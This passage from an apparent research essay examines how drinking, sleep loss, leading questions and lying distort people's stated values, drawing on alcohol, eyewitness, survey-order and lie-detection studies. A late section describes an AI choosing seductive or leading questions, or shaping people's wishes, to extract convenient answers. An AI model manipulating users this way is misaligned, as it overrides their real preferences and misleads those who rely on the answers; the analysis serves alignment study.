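When drink makes her agreeable, she accepts one wrong bill in four. If half the bills are wrong, she is still right 86 per cent of the time, and her accuracy has hardly changed. The two measures do show that she has become more willing to accept wrong bills.

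These measures don't detect a change in what she cares about, and a researcher can't calculate them for the savings question, because nobody knows which "yes" answers are hits and which are false alarms. Suppose one person in ten has the considered answer "give it away". At the sober rates in the table, 18 per cent of people would say they want to give their savings away. At the agreeable rates, 32 per cent would. If half of drunk people say so, agreeableness measured on bills accounts for 14 points of the rise. The other 18 points could come from changed wishes or from a tendency to say yes that appears only on value questions. Both belong to the value-specific difference, and testing people on more bills won't separate them.

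Rewording the value question helps a little, because someone who agrees with everything will also say yes to "Do you want to keep your savings?", while someone whose wishes have changed will say no. But rewording won't reveal a tendency to choose the bolder option, because that option stays the same however the friend words the question.

The woman's answers about the bills can also be misleading, because how readily a person says yes depends partly on how much they mind each kind of mistake. If she accepts wrong totals because she no longer minds being overcharged, the change in what she cares about will show up as response bias. Paying her for correct answers reduces this problem, unless drink also makes her care less about money.

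### Accuracy on checkable tasks

Alcohol worsens performance on many tasks. In *Temporal Dynamics of Subtle Cognitive Change*, an experiment with short digital tests, drinkers matched fewer symbols within a time limit and recalled fewer items. Their reactions were slower and more variable, as one would expect from random error. One test showed no impairment.

*What does current science tell us about the accuracy, reliability, and completeness of intoxicated witnesses?* systematically reviews 19 studies, most of them with average blood alcohol between 0.03 and 0.09 per cent. Drunk witnesses reported less about events than sober witnesses did, but what they reported was about as accurate. *A meta-analysis of the effects of acute alcohol intoxication on witness recall*, by Jores, Colloff and colleagues, found the same when it pooled results across studies. An error model that counted every omission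 as a mistake would therefore discount a drunk witness's statements too heavily.

Alcohol can also bias people towards one answer without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *The effects of acute alcohol intoxication on the cognitive mechanisms underlying false facial recognition*, Colloff and Flowe (2016) gave 100 women either tonic water or enough vodka to reach a blood alcohol level of about 0.06 per cent, and misled some of them about which they were drinking. The women studied 60 faces and later looked at a second set and said which faces they had seen before. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the women who had drunk vodka said "seen before" more often. Some of them took the test at home a day later, when sober, so the bias may come from how drunk people store faces rather than how they answer questions.

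In *Moderate Alcohol Intake Changes Visual Perception by Enhancing V1 Inhibitory Surround Interactions*, people judged the angle of a pattern whose tilted surroundings made it look tilted the opposite way. Alcohol strengthened this illusion, which is an error in a consistent direction, and also made small differences in angle harder to detect.

*Sleep Deprivation and Memory* pools many studies and gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Losing sleep before learning something lowered later memory by 0.62, which would put the average rested person ahead of about 73 per cent of the sleep-deprived. Losing sleep after learning lowered it by 0.28, which would make that figure about 61 per cent. Other abilities hold up better. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, people took 316 milliseconds to react to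 a signal when tired and 286 when rested, but the number of correct answers did not change significantly on any of the tests that counted them, and on several tests people answered faster when tired.

On this evidence, a modeller needs a separate accuracy figure for each dose and each kind of task, rather than a single figure for drunk or tired people like the 60 per cent in the invented savings example. The modeller then has to decide which task a question about savings most resembles.

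### Alcohol and moral dilemmas

In *The drunk utilitarian*, Duke and Bègue (2015) breathalysed 103 drinkers in two bars in Grenoble and gave them a moral dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, pulling a lever diverts the trolley to a track where it kills one person instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call it utilitarian to sacrifice one person to save five. Blood alcohol correlated with utilitarian preferences at 0.31, accounting for about a tenth of the variation. The link was clear for the footbridge version but not statistically significant for the switch version.

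Each of the three effects could explain this result. Duke and Bègue favour reduced empathy, which is a change in what people care about. *The drunk utilitarian*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, suggests that drunk people are readier to do whatever seems bold, which is a lean. Random error could also explain the result. Most sober people refuse to push the man, so random answers would raise the number who agree. Most sober people agree to pull the lever in the switch case, so random answers would lower that number. A fourth possibility is that some people always thought pushing was right but would only say so when drunk.

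*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews a method that separates some of these explanations. Each dilemma comes in four versions, which vary whether acting does more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbids or requires the act. In one set, a hospital director must decide what to do about a volunteer with a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can give her a drug that would stop the virus from spreading but kill her. In the other two, the director can take her out of quarantine for treatment that would save her. The virus is deadly to others in some versions and causes only stomach cramps in the rest. From the pattern of answers, the method estimates a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral rules, and general preference for doing nothing. It can therefore distinguish a taste for bold action from a concern for the greater number. It can't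 distinguish random error from indifference, since a person who answers at random and a person who cares about neither consequences nor rules would both score low on the two sensitivities.

A preregistered experiment in Poland later used this method with 329 people, randomly assigned to drink alcohol, a placebo or plain juice. The alcohol group averaged about 0.07 per cent blood alcohol when they began the questions. The researchers predicted that alcohol would make people more willing to push the man and would lower all three of the method's scores. It had no significant effect on any of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to push averaged 3.1 with alcohol, 2.6 with juice and 3.3 with the placebo. Any increase was therefore more likely due to the suggestion of drinking than to the alcohol itself, though only about a quarter of the placebo group believed they had drunk any. Two smaller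 experiments, with 40 and 48 people, had also found no effect on moral judgements. *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, the study of 48 people, did find that alcohol altered empathic responses to facial expressions, which counts against the idea that reduced empathy is enough to change people's moral judgements.

Giving people alcohol has thus not reproduced the correlation found in Grenoble. The correlation may still hold among drinkers if people who get very drunk are also less troubled by harming others. The Polish participants drank alone in a laboratory, and their blood alcohol may already have been falling, so the experiment does not rule out an effect at higher doses or in company.

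The study also included a checkable test, the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. The drinkers did no worse on it than the people who drank juice. This fits the carry-over assumption, since the same dose left both kinds of answer intact, but it is a poor test because there was no measured error to carry over.

Drink may affect people's answers about what they would be willing to do more than their answers about what is right. In *Alcohol and morality*, Paruzel-Czachura, Pypno and Sorokowski (2023) assigned 387 people to alcohol, a placebo or neither, and found that a single drink made people more ready to say they would harm others or behave impurely. Paruzel-Czachura suggests in PsyPost's *A single alcoholic drink can shift your moral boundaries, study finds* that drinkers probably "still think the same about moral issues" but are more willing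 to do wrong. If she is right, a model needs separate entries for "Is it right to give this money away?" and "Would you give it away?"

Drink also affects how people respond to unfairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In two studies, drunk players made offers as generous as sober players did but refused unfair ones more often, including when the researchers had decided at random who drank. This is a problem for a modeller who wants to apply a bias measured in one task to another. The women in Colloff and Flowe's experiment leaned towards saying they had seen a face, whereas the drunk players were readier to say no to an offer. A correction based on the answers about faces would therefore shift predictions about the offers in the wrong direction.

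### Sleep loss and moral dilemmas

In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007), Killgore and colleagues tested 26 adults at a US Army research institute, first rested and then after 53 hours awake. The participants judged whether various courses of action were appropriate. Sleep loss slowed them significantly only on emotionally charged moral dilemmas. Their verdicts did not shift overall, but the effect of sleep loss depended on their scores on an emotional intelligence questionnaire. According to The Last Psychiatrist's *Sleep Loss And Moral Judgment* (2007), a blog post that draws on the full paper, people with average scores approved 2 of 10 actions when rested and 4 of 10 when sleep-deprived, while people with high scores did not change.

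In the AASM press release *Sleep deprivation affects moral judgment*, Killgore describes the change in his participants' judgments as a change in how lenient their response style was, which signal detection theory calls response bias. He did not think they had become less moral. But people who minded harm less would have given the same verdicts, and the dilemmas have no correct answers that could show which explanation is right.

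The design also lacked a group that answered twice while rested, and answering twice can itself change judgements. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, people judged moral dilemmas more severely the second time they saw them on the same day, though their choices stayed the same. A similar effect in Killgore's experiment would have partly hidden the shift towards approval, so repetition is unlikely to have caused that shift. The shift appeared in only part of a sample of 26, which is a greater worry.

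Later experiments have mostly failed to find changes in moral choices. In *The impact of one night of sleep deprivation on moral judgments*, Tempesta, Couyoumdjian and colleagues (2012) gave 48 students 30 dilemmas after a night's sleep and another 30 after a night awake. The students were no more willing to accept moral violations when tired. They answered faster, but only on dilemmas with little emotional charge, so the slowing that Killgore and colleagues saw on emotional ones did not replicate either. But one night awake is much milder than 53 hours, and Tempesta and colleagues suggest that only longer sleep loss affects the verdicts.

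Dickinson (2026), in *Nighttime Ethics*, tested whether tired people fall back on a default. His 105 participants made choices for real money between 3 and 5 in the afternoon and between 3 and 5 in the morning. They rated their sleepiness at 4.0 out of 9 in the afternoon and 7.4 at night. Dickinson predicted that at night people with lax ethical habits would behave worse and people with strict ones better, but found neither effect. In a version of the trolley problem that put other participants' earnings at risk instead of lives, the share of utilitarian choices was the same at both times.

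The one difference was in honesty: when people reported a die roll that nobody else saw, more of them claimed the highest-paying result at night. The average payout they claimed, Dickinson's main measure for this task, did not rise significantly. Cheating also did not increase at night in a coin-flipping task where it took money from another participant. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review that found few studies of ethical decisions, describes one experiment in which people cheated more after a week of sleeping five to six hours a night.

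Tiredness may have more effect on the reasons people give. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* found slightly lower scores for principled moral reasoning during night shifts than during the day. It compares this with a larger drop among military cadets who slept two and a half hours a night for five days. The cadets who scored highest when rested dropped the most, but people with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time even without losing sleep.

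A decision about savings depends most on how much people care about the future, and there is little evidence on how lack of sleep affects this. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* reviews whether deprivation makes people prefer smaller, sooner rewards to larger, later ones. Only three of the studies it reviews concern sleep, and each was small.

### Whether sober answers should be the standard

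Even a complete set of such measurements would show only how drunk or tired answers differ from sober and rested ones. Stuart Armstrong, in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, argues that calling the sober answers the real ones is a further choice. In his view, when a person gives conflicting answers about something she has not thought through, there is often no fact about which answer expresses her true values. The conflict can be settled in several reasonable ways, and choosing one also depends on values. Whoever chooses between a drunk answer and a sober one is also either drunk or sober at the time, usually sober. This is a difficulty for a model that lists sobriety among the good conditions, since a designer who preferred the drunk answers could fit the same data.

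The best reply starts from the bill. The woman wants the total to be right whether she is drunk or sober, and she will probably accept a calculator's correction in either state. If she is worse at sums after several drinks, she has a reason, even while drunk, to leave them to her sober self, but no such reason when sober to leave them to her drunk self. Her answer about her savings rests partly on similar judgements, such as how much is in the account, how long it would last, and whether a stranger's story is plausible. Where she gets those wrong, we can justify discounting her answer by an aim she has in both states, without preferring sober people's values. Legal tests of capacity rely on a similar idea when they assess whether a person can understand and weigh a decision.

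This reply justifies a discount only as large as the impairment that researchers measure. The dose in the Polish experiment did not lower scores on the reflection test, so at that dose the reply would justify very little discount. It also gives no guidance about changed wishes, which her arithmetic does not measure.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay recalls a legend that the ancient Sumerians considered every major decision once drunk and once sober, and acted only if they reached the same answer both times. Herodotus tells much the same story about the Persians. The rule avoids calling either judgment mistaken, but it favours inaction. If the woman's drunk and sober judgments differ, she keeps her savings, as she wanted when sober.

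A drunk answer sometimes deserves more trust than a sober one. Suppose a shy man is asked in front of his colleagues whether he would like to leave his job. In this invented example, if he wants to leave, he says so 20 per cent of the time when sober and 60 per cent when drunk. If he does not want to leave, he says that he does 2 per cent of the time when sober and 10 per cent when drunk. "I want to leave" is therefore stronger evidence when he is sober, with a likelihood ratio of 10 rather than 6. But a sober "I'm happy here" is nearly worthless as evidence, because he would probably say it even if he wanted to leave. A listener who started at 50 per cent should put the chance that he wants to leave at 45 per cent after a sober denial and 31 per cent after a drunk one.

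The model can handle his case, because being sober in front of his colleagues is a poor condition for answering this question. Drink weakens his fear of embarrassment as well as worsening his arithmetic, so it would be wrong to discount his drunken answer only by how much worse his arithmetic gets. A friend can learn more by asking him again when he is sober, rested and alone with someone he trusts. If he repeats what he said when drunk, the drink probably made him candid. If he takes it back even then, he may have made a mistake, or he may have wanted something that night that he no longer wants, in which case Armstrong's choice still has to be made.

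## Answers to leading questions

If the friend in the restaurant asks, "Do you want to give your savings away, or keep them?", both answers are open. If the friend asks, "You'd love to give your savings away, wouldn't you?", yes is the easy answer, and the woman may say it even if she is sober. *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) describes a leading question as one whose form or content suggests to a witness which answer the questioner wants, or leads the witness to it.

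A question can lead people towards an answer by taking something for granted. "How fast was the white car going when it ran the stop sign?" assumes that the car ran the sign. A question can also ask people to agree with a statement, which some people do more or less regardless of its content. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports an effect of this kind in a 1974 American opinion survey, and it generally appeared again in 1982. An earlier question can also affect the next answer by bringing up a principle or a comparison. Hearing what everyone else in a group has said affects people's answers too.

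### Why the direction of the error matters

Alcohol can bias people towards one answer, but many of the errors it causes may be random. A leading question is designed to push people towards a particular answer. Suppose a question pushes people towards yes, so that they say yes 95 per cent of the time when yes is right and 60 per cent of the time when no is right (invented figures).

A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so a listener who was undecided beforehand should be only about 61 per cent confident that it is right. People say "no" 40 per cent of the time when no is right and 5 per cent of the time when yes is right, so a "no" has a likelihood ratio of 8, and the same listener should be about 89 per cent confident in it.

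| Question | Confidence in a "yes" | Confidence in a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, 90% accurate | 90% | 90% |
| Neutral, 67.5% accurate | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Pushes towards yes, 67.5% accurate overall | 61% | 89% |

The last two rows have the same overall accuracy when half the right answers are yes. A modeller who recorded only that accuracy would trust a "yes" slightly too much and a "no" far too little. If the woman says no to "You'd love to give your savings away, wouldn't you?", her friend can rely on that almost as much as on a sober answer to a neutral question. If she says yes, and her friend had thought there was a 5 per cent chance that she wants to give the money away, that chance rises only to about 8 per cent.

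Asking more people doesn't correct the bias from a leading question. If 500 people in a group of 1,000 would answer yes after careful thought, random mistakes in both directions cancel out on average, and the expected number of yeses stays at 500. The leading question produces about 775 yeses, and a larger sample would only measure that wrong share more precisely.

A question that leans the other way does help. Suppose the friend also asks "You'd hate to lose your savings, wouldn't you?", and that this pushes the woman towards keeping the money exactly as hard as the other question pushes her towards giving it away. If she says both times that she wants to give it away, the likelihood ratios multiply to about 12.7, and a friend who was undecided beforehand should be 93 per cent confident that she does. If she goes along with both questions, which happens 57 per cent of the time at these rates,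 the ratios cancel and the friend learns nothing. The calculation also assumes that her first answer does not influence her second, which is doubtful when both questions are asked at the same dinner.

### Car speeds and broken glass

Loftus and Palmer tested leading questions about something checkable, the speed of cars. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit", "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into" or "contacted" each other. The average estimate was about 41 miles per hour for "smashed into" and about 32 for "contacted".

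The true speed was known for four of the films, which showed staged crashes. Students' estimates averaged 37.7 miles per hour for the crash at 20 miles per hour, and 39.7 and 36.1 for the two at 40. Doubling the real speed made almost no difference to their estimates, while changing one verb moved them by 9 miles per hour. People who can hardly judge something are likely to base their answer on whatever else is available.

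In a second experiment, 150 students watched one film. Fifty heard the speed question with "smashed", 50 heard it with "hit", and 50 got no question about speed. A week later they were all asked, "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed. The difference remained among students who had given similar speed estimates, so higher estimates alone do not explain it.

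Loftus and Palmer propose that the students combined the film and the leading question that followed it into one memory, and could no longer tell which details came from which. Every group was asked the same question about glass. If this explanation is right, a friend who has asked the woman a leading question at dinner can't undo its effect by asking a neutral one the next morning.

These figures show only how often people report glass that wasn't there. To build an error model, a modeller also needs to know how often people report glass when it was there. If that rate were 80 per cent after either verb (an invented figure), the likelihood ratio of a "yes" would be 5.7 after "hit" and 2.5 after "smashed".

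The speed result has not held up well. *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?* (Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg, 2024) lists several failed or mixed attempts to repeat it and adds a new one. Holmes and colleagues showed 1,204 people online a short clip of a crash and found no overall difference between "smashed" and "hit", or between "smashed" and "contacted". People who wrote shorter descriptions of the crash beforehand were more likely to show the expected effect, perhaps because they remembered it less clearly and so were more easily swayed by the verb. But that analysis was exploratory, and the study used only one clip, whereas the original speed experiment used seven.

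In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, the psychologist Zwaan describes an interview in which Loftus recalled that the students may have heard glass breaking. If so, some of the "yes" answers could have been reasonable guesses based on a real sound, although this wouldn't explain why they were more common after "smashed". Zwaan is preparing a replication in about 20 languages.

The evidence that misleading statements after an event change people's answers is stronger than the evidence for changing a single verb in a question. In *The misinformation effect* (2026), Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, showed people a car accident made in a video game and later gave some of them false statements from other witnesses about a traffic sign. These people chose the correct sign less often than people who read nothing misleading. To see whether people were only reporting what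 they thought the experimenters wanted, the researchers then ran a version in which participants bet points on their answers. The effect was smaller but did not disappear. Scoring the bets requires a known correct answer, so this test can't be used on the woman's answer about whether she wants to keep her savings.

### Journalists, philosophers and reversed answers

The best-known demonstration on value questions is an American survey from 1948. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) reports that 37 per cent of respondents said the United States should admit Communist reporters when asked this first. The figure was 73 per cent when interviewers first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Asking about the United States first lowered support for Russia admitting American reporters from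 about 90 per cent to about 66 per cent.

At least 36 per cent of people would have given a different answer about Communist reporters if the questions had come in the other order, but the two percentages don't show which answer was the mistake. In the car films, the true speed shows which verb led people further astray. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) separates factual from non-factual survey questions by whether the answers can be checked against a true value in this way.

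Survey researchers usually explain the shift by a norm of even-handedness. People who have just said that Russia should let American reporters in find it unfair to keep Russian ones out. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, supports this with data from a later repeat of the experiment. Asking about Communist reporters first lowered support for American reporters only among people who had just refused to admit the Communist ones. Their earlier answer seems to have caused the drop, so an error model for this survey would have to count that answer as part of the condition. Smith cautions that question order also changes who refuses, which makes the groups hard to compare.

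The effect was considerably smaller in that 1980 repeat. Smith's counts imply that about 57 per cent of respondents would admit Communist reporters when asked about them first, and about 76 per cent when asked second. An error model fitted in 1948 would have been badly wrong by 1980, even though the questions were the same.

Stark and colleagues tested the same explanation on a related pair of questions instead of the journalist ones. The pair asked whether businesses and trade unions should be allowed to spend money on elections. If people want to be even-handed, the order should matter only where they would otherwise favour one side. In the United States, support for businesses rose by about 5 points when the question about unions came first, and support for unions fell by nearly 6 when the question about businesses came first. The effect also appeared in five of the six other countries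 where people favoured one side, and in none of the four samples where they favoured neither. It did not depend consistently on education.

Questions about abortion showed a different pattern. Fewer people support legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they have just answered a question about abortion in the case of a serious defect in the baby. In the original American study, support dropped by 12.6 points, while answers to the question about the defect did not change with the order. One explanation is that a strong reason makes the next one look weak by contrast. But the drop also appeared in Scandinavian countries where people rated the two reasons about equally, so its cause is still unclear.

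Leading questions may move only people who have never thought about the matter. Smith found some support for this in a survey that asked how much confidence people had in major companies, either before or after six statements about feeling powerless. Putting the statements first lowered confidence most, by 23 points, among people who agreed with exactly three of them. Smith suspected that many people in this group had no settled opinion, but his attempts to confirm this gave mixed results.

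Professional philosophers are a harder test, because they have thought about moral dilemmas more than almost anyone. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave them pairs of dilemmas in different orders, including versions of the runaway trolley. The order shifted their verdicts about as much as it shifted those of other academics and of people outside universities. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. Order affected these participants' verdicts just as much, as it did those of philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion on it beforehand.

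This casts doubt on the idea that a question has a single considered answer, since the philosophers had more time, knowledge and practice in careful reasoning than most people ever will. If their verdicts still depend on which case they read first, there may be a different considered answer for each order. A modeller would then have to average over the orders or accept that there is no single answer to find.

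Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), went further and changed people's answers after they had given them. They asked 160 people to mark on a paper form how far they agreed with a list of moral statements. While the participants turned the pages, a hidden strip of paper replaced two of the statements with their opposites, so the marks now expressed the opposite view. The researchers then asked them to read out and explain some of their answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, a failure the researchers call "choice blindness", and about half argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

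Some of them may have been polite, or embarrassed to admit what looked like their own mistake. But in a later experiment on political opinions by Strandberg and colleagues, people's attitudes were still shifted towards the false answer after a week, and more so among those who had made up arguments for it. So if a friend falsely tells the woman in the morning that she had decided to give her savings away, she might come to agree and be able to explain why.

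The effect of "smashed" on speed estimates looks fragile compared with these results. A modeller who used the 2024 data to set the strength of all leading questions would set it close to zero, and would then treat either answer about the reporters as the person's real view. This comparison is unfair because one effect comes from changing a verb and the other from changing the order of questions. People who watched a film also have some memory to check a suggestion against, while many people in 1948 may never have had a view about Communist reporters. Still, the comparison suggests that the modeller should measure the effect of the same kind of change on both checkable questions and value questions before assuming that errors on one carry over to the other.

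### Leading someone and giving a reason

An answer can change for a good reason. If the friend points out that the savings would cover only four months' rent, and the woman switches from "give" to "keep", the friend should not discount the new answer. A considered answer has to be informed, and learning this fact has brought the woman closer to hers.

Rewording the question to suggest the opposite answer helps to tell the cases apart, because an answer that the wording produced will reverse too. If the fact about the rent changed her mind, she will want to keep the money whichever answer the question suggests and whether she hears about the rent early or late.

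Wording can carry information, though. Holmes and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people valued a basketball player more if he "makes 60 per cent" of his free throws than if he "misses 40 per cent". The two descriptions are equivalent, but readers inferred from the writer's choice that the player was better or worse than average. The wording had no effect on people who knew a lot about basketball, who didn't need the hint. A witness who hears a police officer say "smashed" may likewise assume that the officer has inspected the cars. This inference is sensible, but it leads to a mistake in an experiment that assigns the verb at random. Reversing the wording would change the answer in both the police interview and the experiment, so a modeller also has to ask whether the questioner knew something.

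The reporters are a more difficult case. Fairness is a reason, and people who thought of it only at the second question may have answered that question better as a result. But fairness requires only that the two countries receive the same treatment. It doesn't determine whether to admit both sets of reporters or neither, and the order of the questions pushed people towards one or the other. The sensible remedy is to show the person both questions together and let her revise both answers. If her final answers still depend on which question came first, we should discount only that remaining effect of the order.

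Asking people to justify an answer is a poor test of whether a reason produced it. Participants in Hall and colleagues' study gave coherent arguments for views they had not expressed.

Checkable questions offer a better test. Suppose that the woman, when sober, accepts 90 per cent of correct bills and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If the waiter adds up each bill in front of her, she might accept 98 per cent of the correct ones and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. If he only looks impatient and says "That's all fine, isn't it?", she might accept 97 per cent and 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but researchers could measure such a difference. Reasons help people tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas pressure makes them say yes more often to both. Researchers could test a style of argument by using it equally often for right and wrong answers. If it moves people just as far towards the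 wrong ones, it is pushing them without informing them, and there is a case for discounting the answers it produces about values.

### An AI that chooses its own questions

In the examples so far, a friend, a researcher or a waiter asked the question. In Armstrong's case of cake and death, the AI writes the questions, and people answer "death" only if the wording is seductive enough. A utility function that depends on the wording fits their answers, and it ranks death above cake in worlds where the AI asked the seductive question. If death is easier to supply than cake, an AI that maximises this function will ask the seductive question and then act on the answer.

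Armstrong argues that forbidding the AI to treat its own questions as part of what people value would not solve the problem, because a question, once asked, is a vibration in the air, and a utility function can refer to that vibration without mentioning the AI. He thinks the AI has to know that people are irrational, recognise the seductive question as a case of this irrationality, and have principles for deciding how to ask questions.

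An error model supplies part of this, as the figures for the leading question show. Suppose an AI starts out undecided, at 50 per cent, about whether the woman wants to give her savings away, and asks the question that pushes towards yes. It can expect a "yes" 77.5 per cent of the time. If it treats her reply like a sober answer to a neutral question, a "yes" raises its belief to 90 per cent and a "no" lowers it to 10. On average it will end up at 72 per cent, a gain of 22 points that comes from how it worded the question. An AI that would find it convenient if she gave the money away could benefit from asking this way.

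An AI that uses the right figures cannot raise or lower its estimate on average by asking a leading question. A "yes" raises the estimate from 50 per cent to 61.3 and a "no" lowers it to 11.1, but the average, weighted by how likely each answer is, is still exactly 50. The same is true for any question and any starting estimate, provided the AI updates by Bayes' rule. If the AI wants to know her considered answer, it even has a reason to avoid the leading question, because its best guess would be right 67.5 per cent of the time after a leading question, against 90 per cent after a neutral one.

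This protection works only if the figures are right for the question the AI actually asks. Researchers can measure a few dozen phrasings on bills and film clips, but an AI can generate millions. If it searches them for the one most likely to yield a convenient answer, it will tend to find phrasings whose influence the error model underestimates. A phrasing that sways people only when the subject is money or death would look harmless in every test on arithmetic. A designer could restrict the AI to phrasings that people have tested, or have someone with no stake in the answer write the questions. Without such limits, the AI can select misleading questions even if it doesn't intend to mislead, and developers who train a system on its users' approval may cause something similar.

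Questions can also change what a person wants. Armstrong argues that where people's values depend on accidents, such as which consideration they met first, a powerful enough agent can arrange those accidents. The woman might then give the same answer when she is sober and rested, whichever way the question leans, because the AI's earlier questions had left her with a settled wish to give her money away. An error model would rate that answer as highly reliable. To prevent this, the designer has to define her considered answer as the one she would have given without the AI's influence. The designer also has to decide which influences count, since an AI that told her about the four months' rent would have influenced her too.

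## Deliberate deception, which the model leaves out

An error model describes people who try to answer correctly and sometimes fail, so it doesn't cover a person who misstates her values on purpose. It also fails when someone else tries to deceive her, even if she answers sincerely, because the deceiver chooses what she sees and hears.

### When the person lies

Suppose the woman in the restaurant wants to impress a friend who admires generosity, so she says she would love to give her savings away, though she intends to keep them. She is sober, the question was neutral, and she knows what she wants. Her skill at checking bills has no bearing on whether the friend should believe her, because her answer depends on the impression she hopes to make.

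A liar also adapts to the listener's corrections. An AI that draws up a restaurant's rota might ask the waiters to rate from 0 to 10 how much they mind working on Saturdays, and give the Saturdays to those who mind least. If it learns that waiters overstate by about 2 points and starts subtracting 2, each waiter has a reason to add another 2. In the end they may all say 10, and the ratings will carry no information. A drunk person, by contrast, does not get drunker because her friend starts discounting what she says. Lying therefore doesn't fit an error model, which needs an error rate that stays the same while the listener uses it.

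When researchers pay people for correct answers to checkable questions, they also remove most of the reasons to lie. An error model fitted to those answers would therefore represent almost no lying, however often the same people lie about their values.

### Measuring how often people lie

Economists study lying with games in which it pays. In a typical version, a person rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but an honest group should report a six about one time in six. If 250 of 600 people report a six, when chance would produce about 100, then roughly 150 of the other 500 lied, or 30 per cent. (The figures are invented, and they assume that every liar claims a six.)

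Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies and found that people lie surprisingly little, giving up on average about three-quarters of the money that lying could have earned them. Further experiments suggested that they did so mainly because they wanted to be honest and to be seen as honest.

The second motive depends on what others can find out. In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018), people drew a number at random and were paid according to the number they reported. The most common lie was to claim the highest number, but some people told a partial lie, such as claiming an 8 after drawing a 3 when the highest number was 10. Partial lies were more common when the experimenter could not verify the draw than in a version where the experimenter could. They also became more common when the highest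 number was less likely to come up.

Both findings make sense if liars want to look honest. A claim to the top prize is suspicious, especially if few people should have won it, and a smaller claim is more believable. But if the experimenter can look up the number, a small lie is as easy to detect as a large one.

Nobody can look up the woman's considered answer, so a lie about her values resembles a lie about a draw that researchers didn't observe. A lying rate measured where researchers can catch liars will therefore tend to understate lying on value questions, and it will leave out lies designed to sound plausible. The comparison of the two games supports this only modestly, because more partial lying doesn't necessarily mean more lying in total.

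How often people lie also depends on what they are lying about. Kajackaite (2018) found that people lied significantly more about a random draw than about how well they had done on a task that took effort. A modeller who took a lying rate from dice would therefore overestimate how often people lie about their performance. For lies about values, that rate could be too high or too low. A person may feel worse about faking her principles than about faking a die roll, but she may also have more to gain from it, since people choose their friends partly for their principles. The modeller also can't work out the rate from the group's answers, as one can with a die, because nobody knows what share of people really want to give their savings away.

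### Detecting lies

Armstrong is more hopeful about lies. *Using lying to detect human values* starts by observing that people sometimes claim values they plainly don't have, and that their grimaces and hesitations give them away. It is odd that lying about values produces any signs if nobody can check another person's values even in principle.

Armstrong's explanation is that people have a model of their own values, which evolution reused for interpreting others. On this account, people's own values feel like facts to them, so lying about values triggers the same responses as lying about facts. He proposes training an AI to detect lies on factual matters, where the trainers know the truth, and then giving it a large collection of statements about morals and preferences. The statements it classes as honest would show what people's models of their own values contain. Applying the lie detector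 to values in this way requires the normative assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

A detector of this kind has to work on facts before anyone can apply it to values, and people, at least, are poor lie detectors. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results from more than 24,000 people who judged, without training or equipment, whether others were lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They identified 47 per cent of lies and mistook 39 per cent of true statements for lies. A verdict of "she's lying" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. Given that verdict, a friend who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the woman was lying would raise it to 23 per cent.

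Software can do better on written statements, but perhaps not when it learns from one kind of statement and then judges another, as Armstrong's AI would. Loconte and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using large language models*, trained a language model on honest and deceptive statements about people's opinions, memories and plans. It did well when its training had included the kind of statement it was tested on, and much worse otherwise.

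Lies about values may also leave fewer traces than lies about facts. Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence, Procedure, and the Upside of Cognitive Error*, argues that courts rely heavily on the limits of the human mind to separate sincere testimony from insincere. A witness who invents an alibi may slip because she has to keep it consistent with times, places and other people's accounts, while someone who falsely says that she loves animals has much less to keep consistent.

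Even a perfect lie detector would not solve the larger problem. A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that people who claim values they obviously lack are usually not lying. In most cases the commenter had observed, they believed that they were kind or loved animals, and unconsciously ignored their own behaviour to the contrary. The detector would correctly class these people as honest, because it compares what a person says with what she believes about herself, which may differ from her considered answer.

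The detector could remove lies, and an error model could then discount sincere answers given in poor conditions. Checkable questions can also test for self-flattery directly. If the woman remembers giving 500 pounds to charity last year but her bank statements show 100, her friend has some reason to discount her when she calls herself generous. Asking about trade-offs also helps. As a comment on the post points out, "I value animals" conveys little information, whereas "I value animals more than economic growth" commits the speaker to something.

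### Rewarding sincere answers

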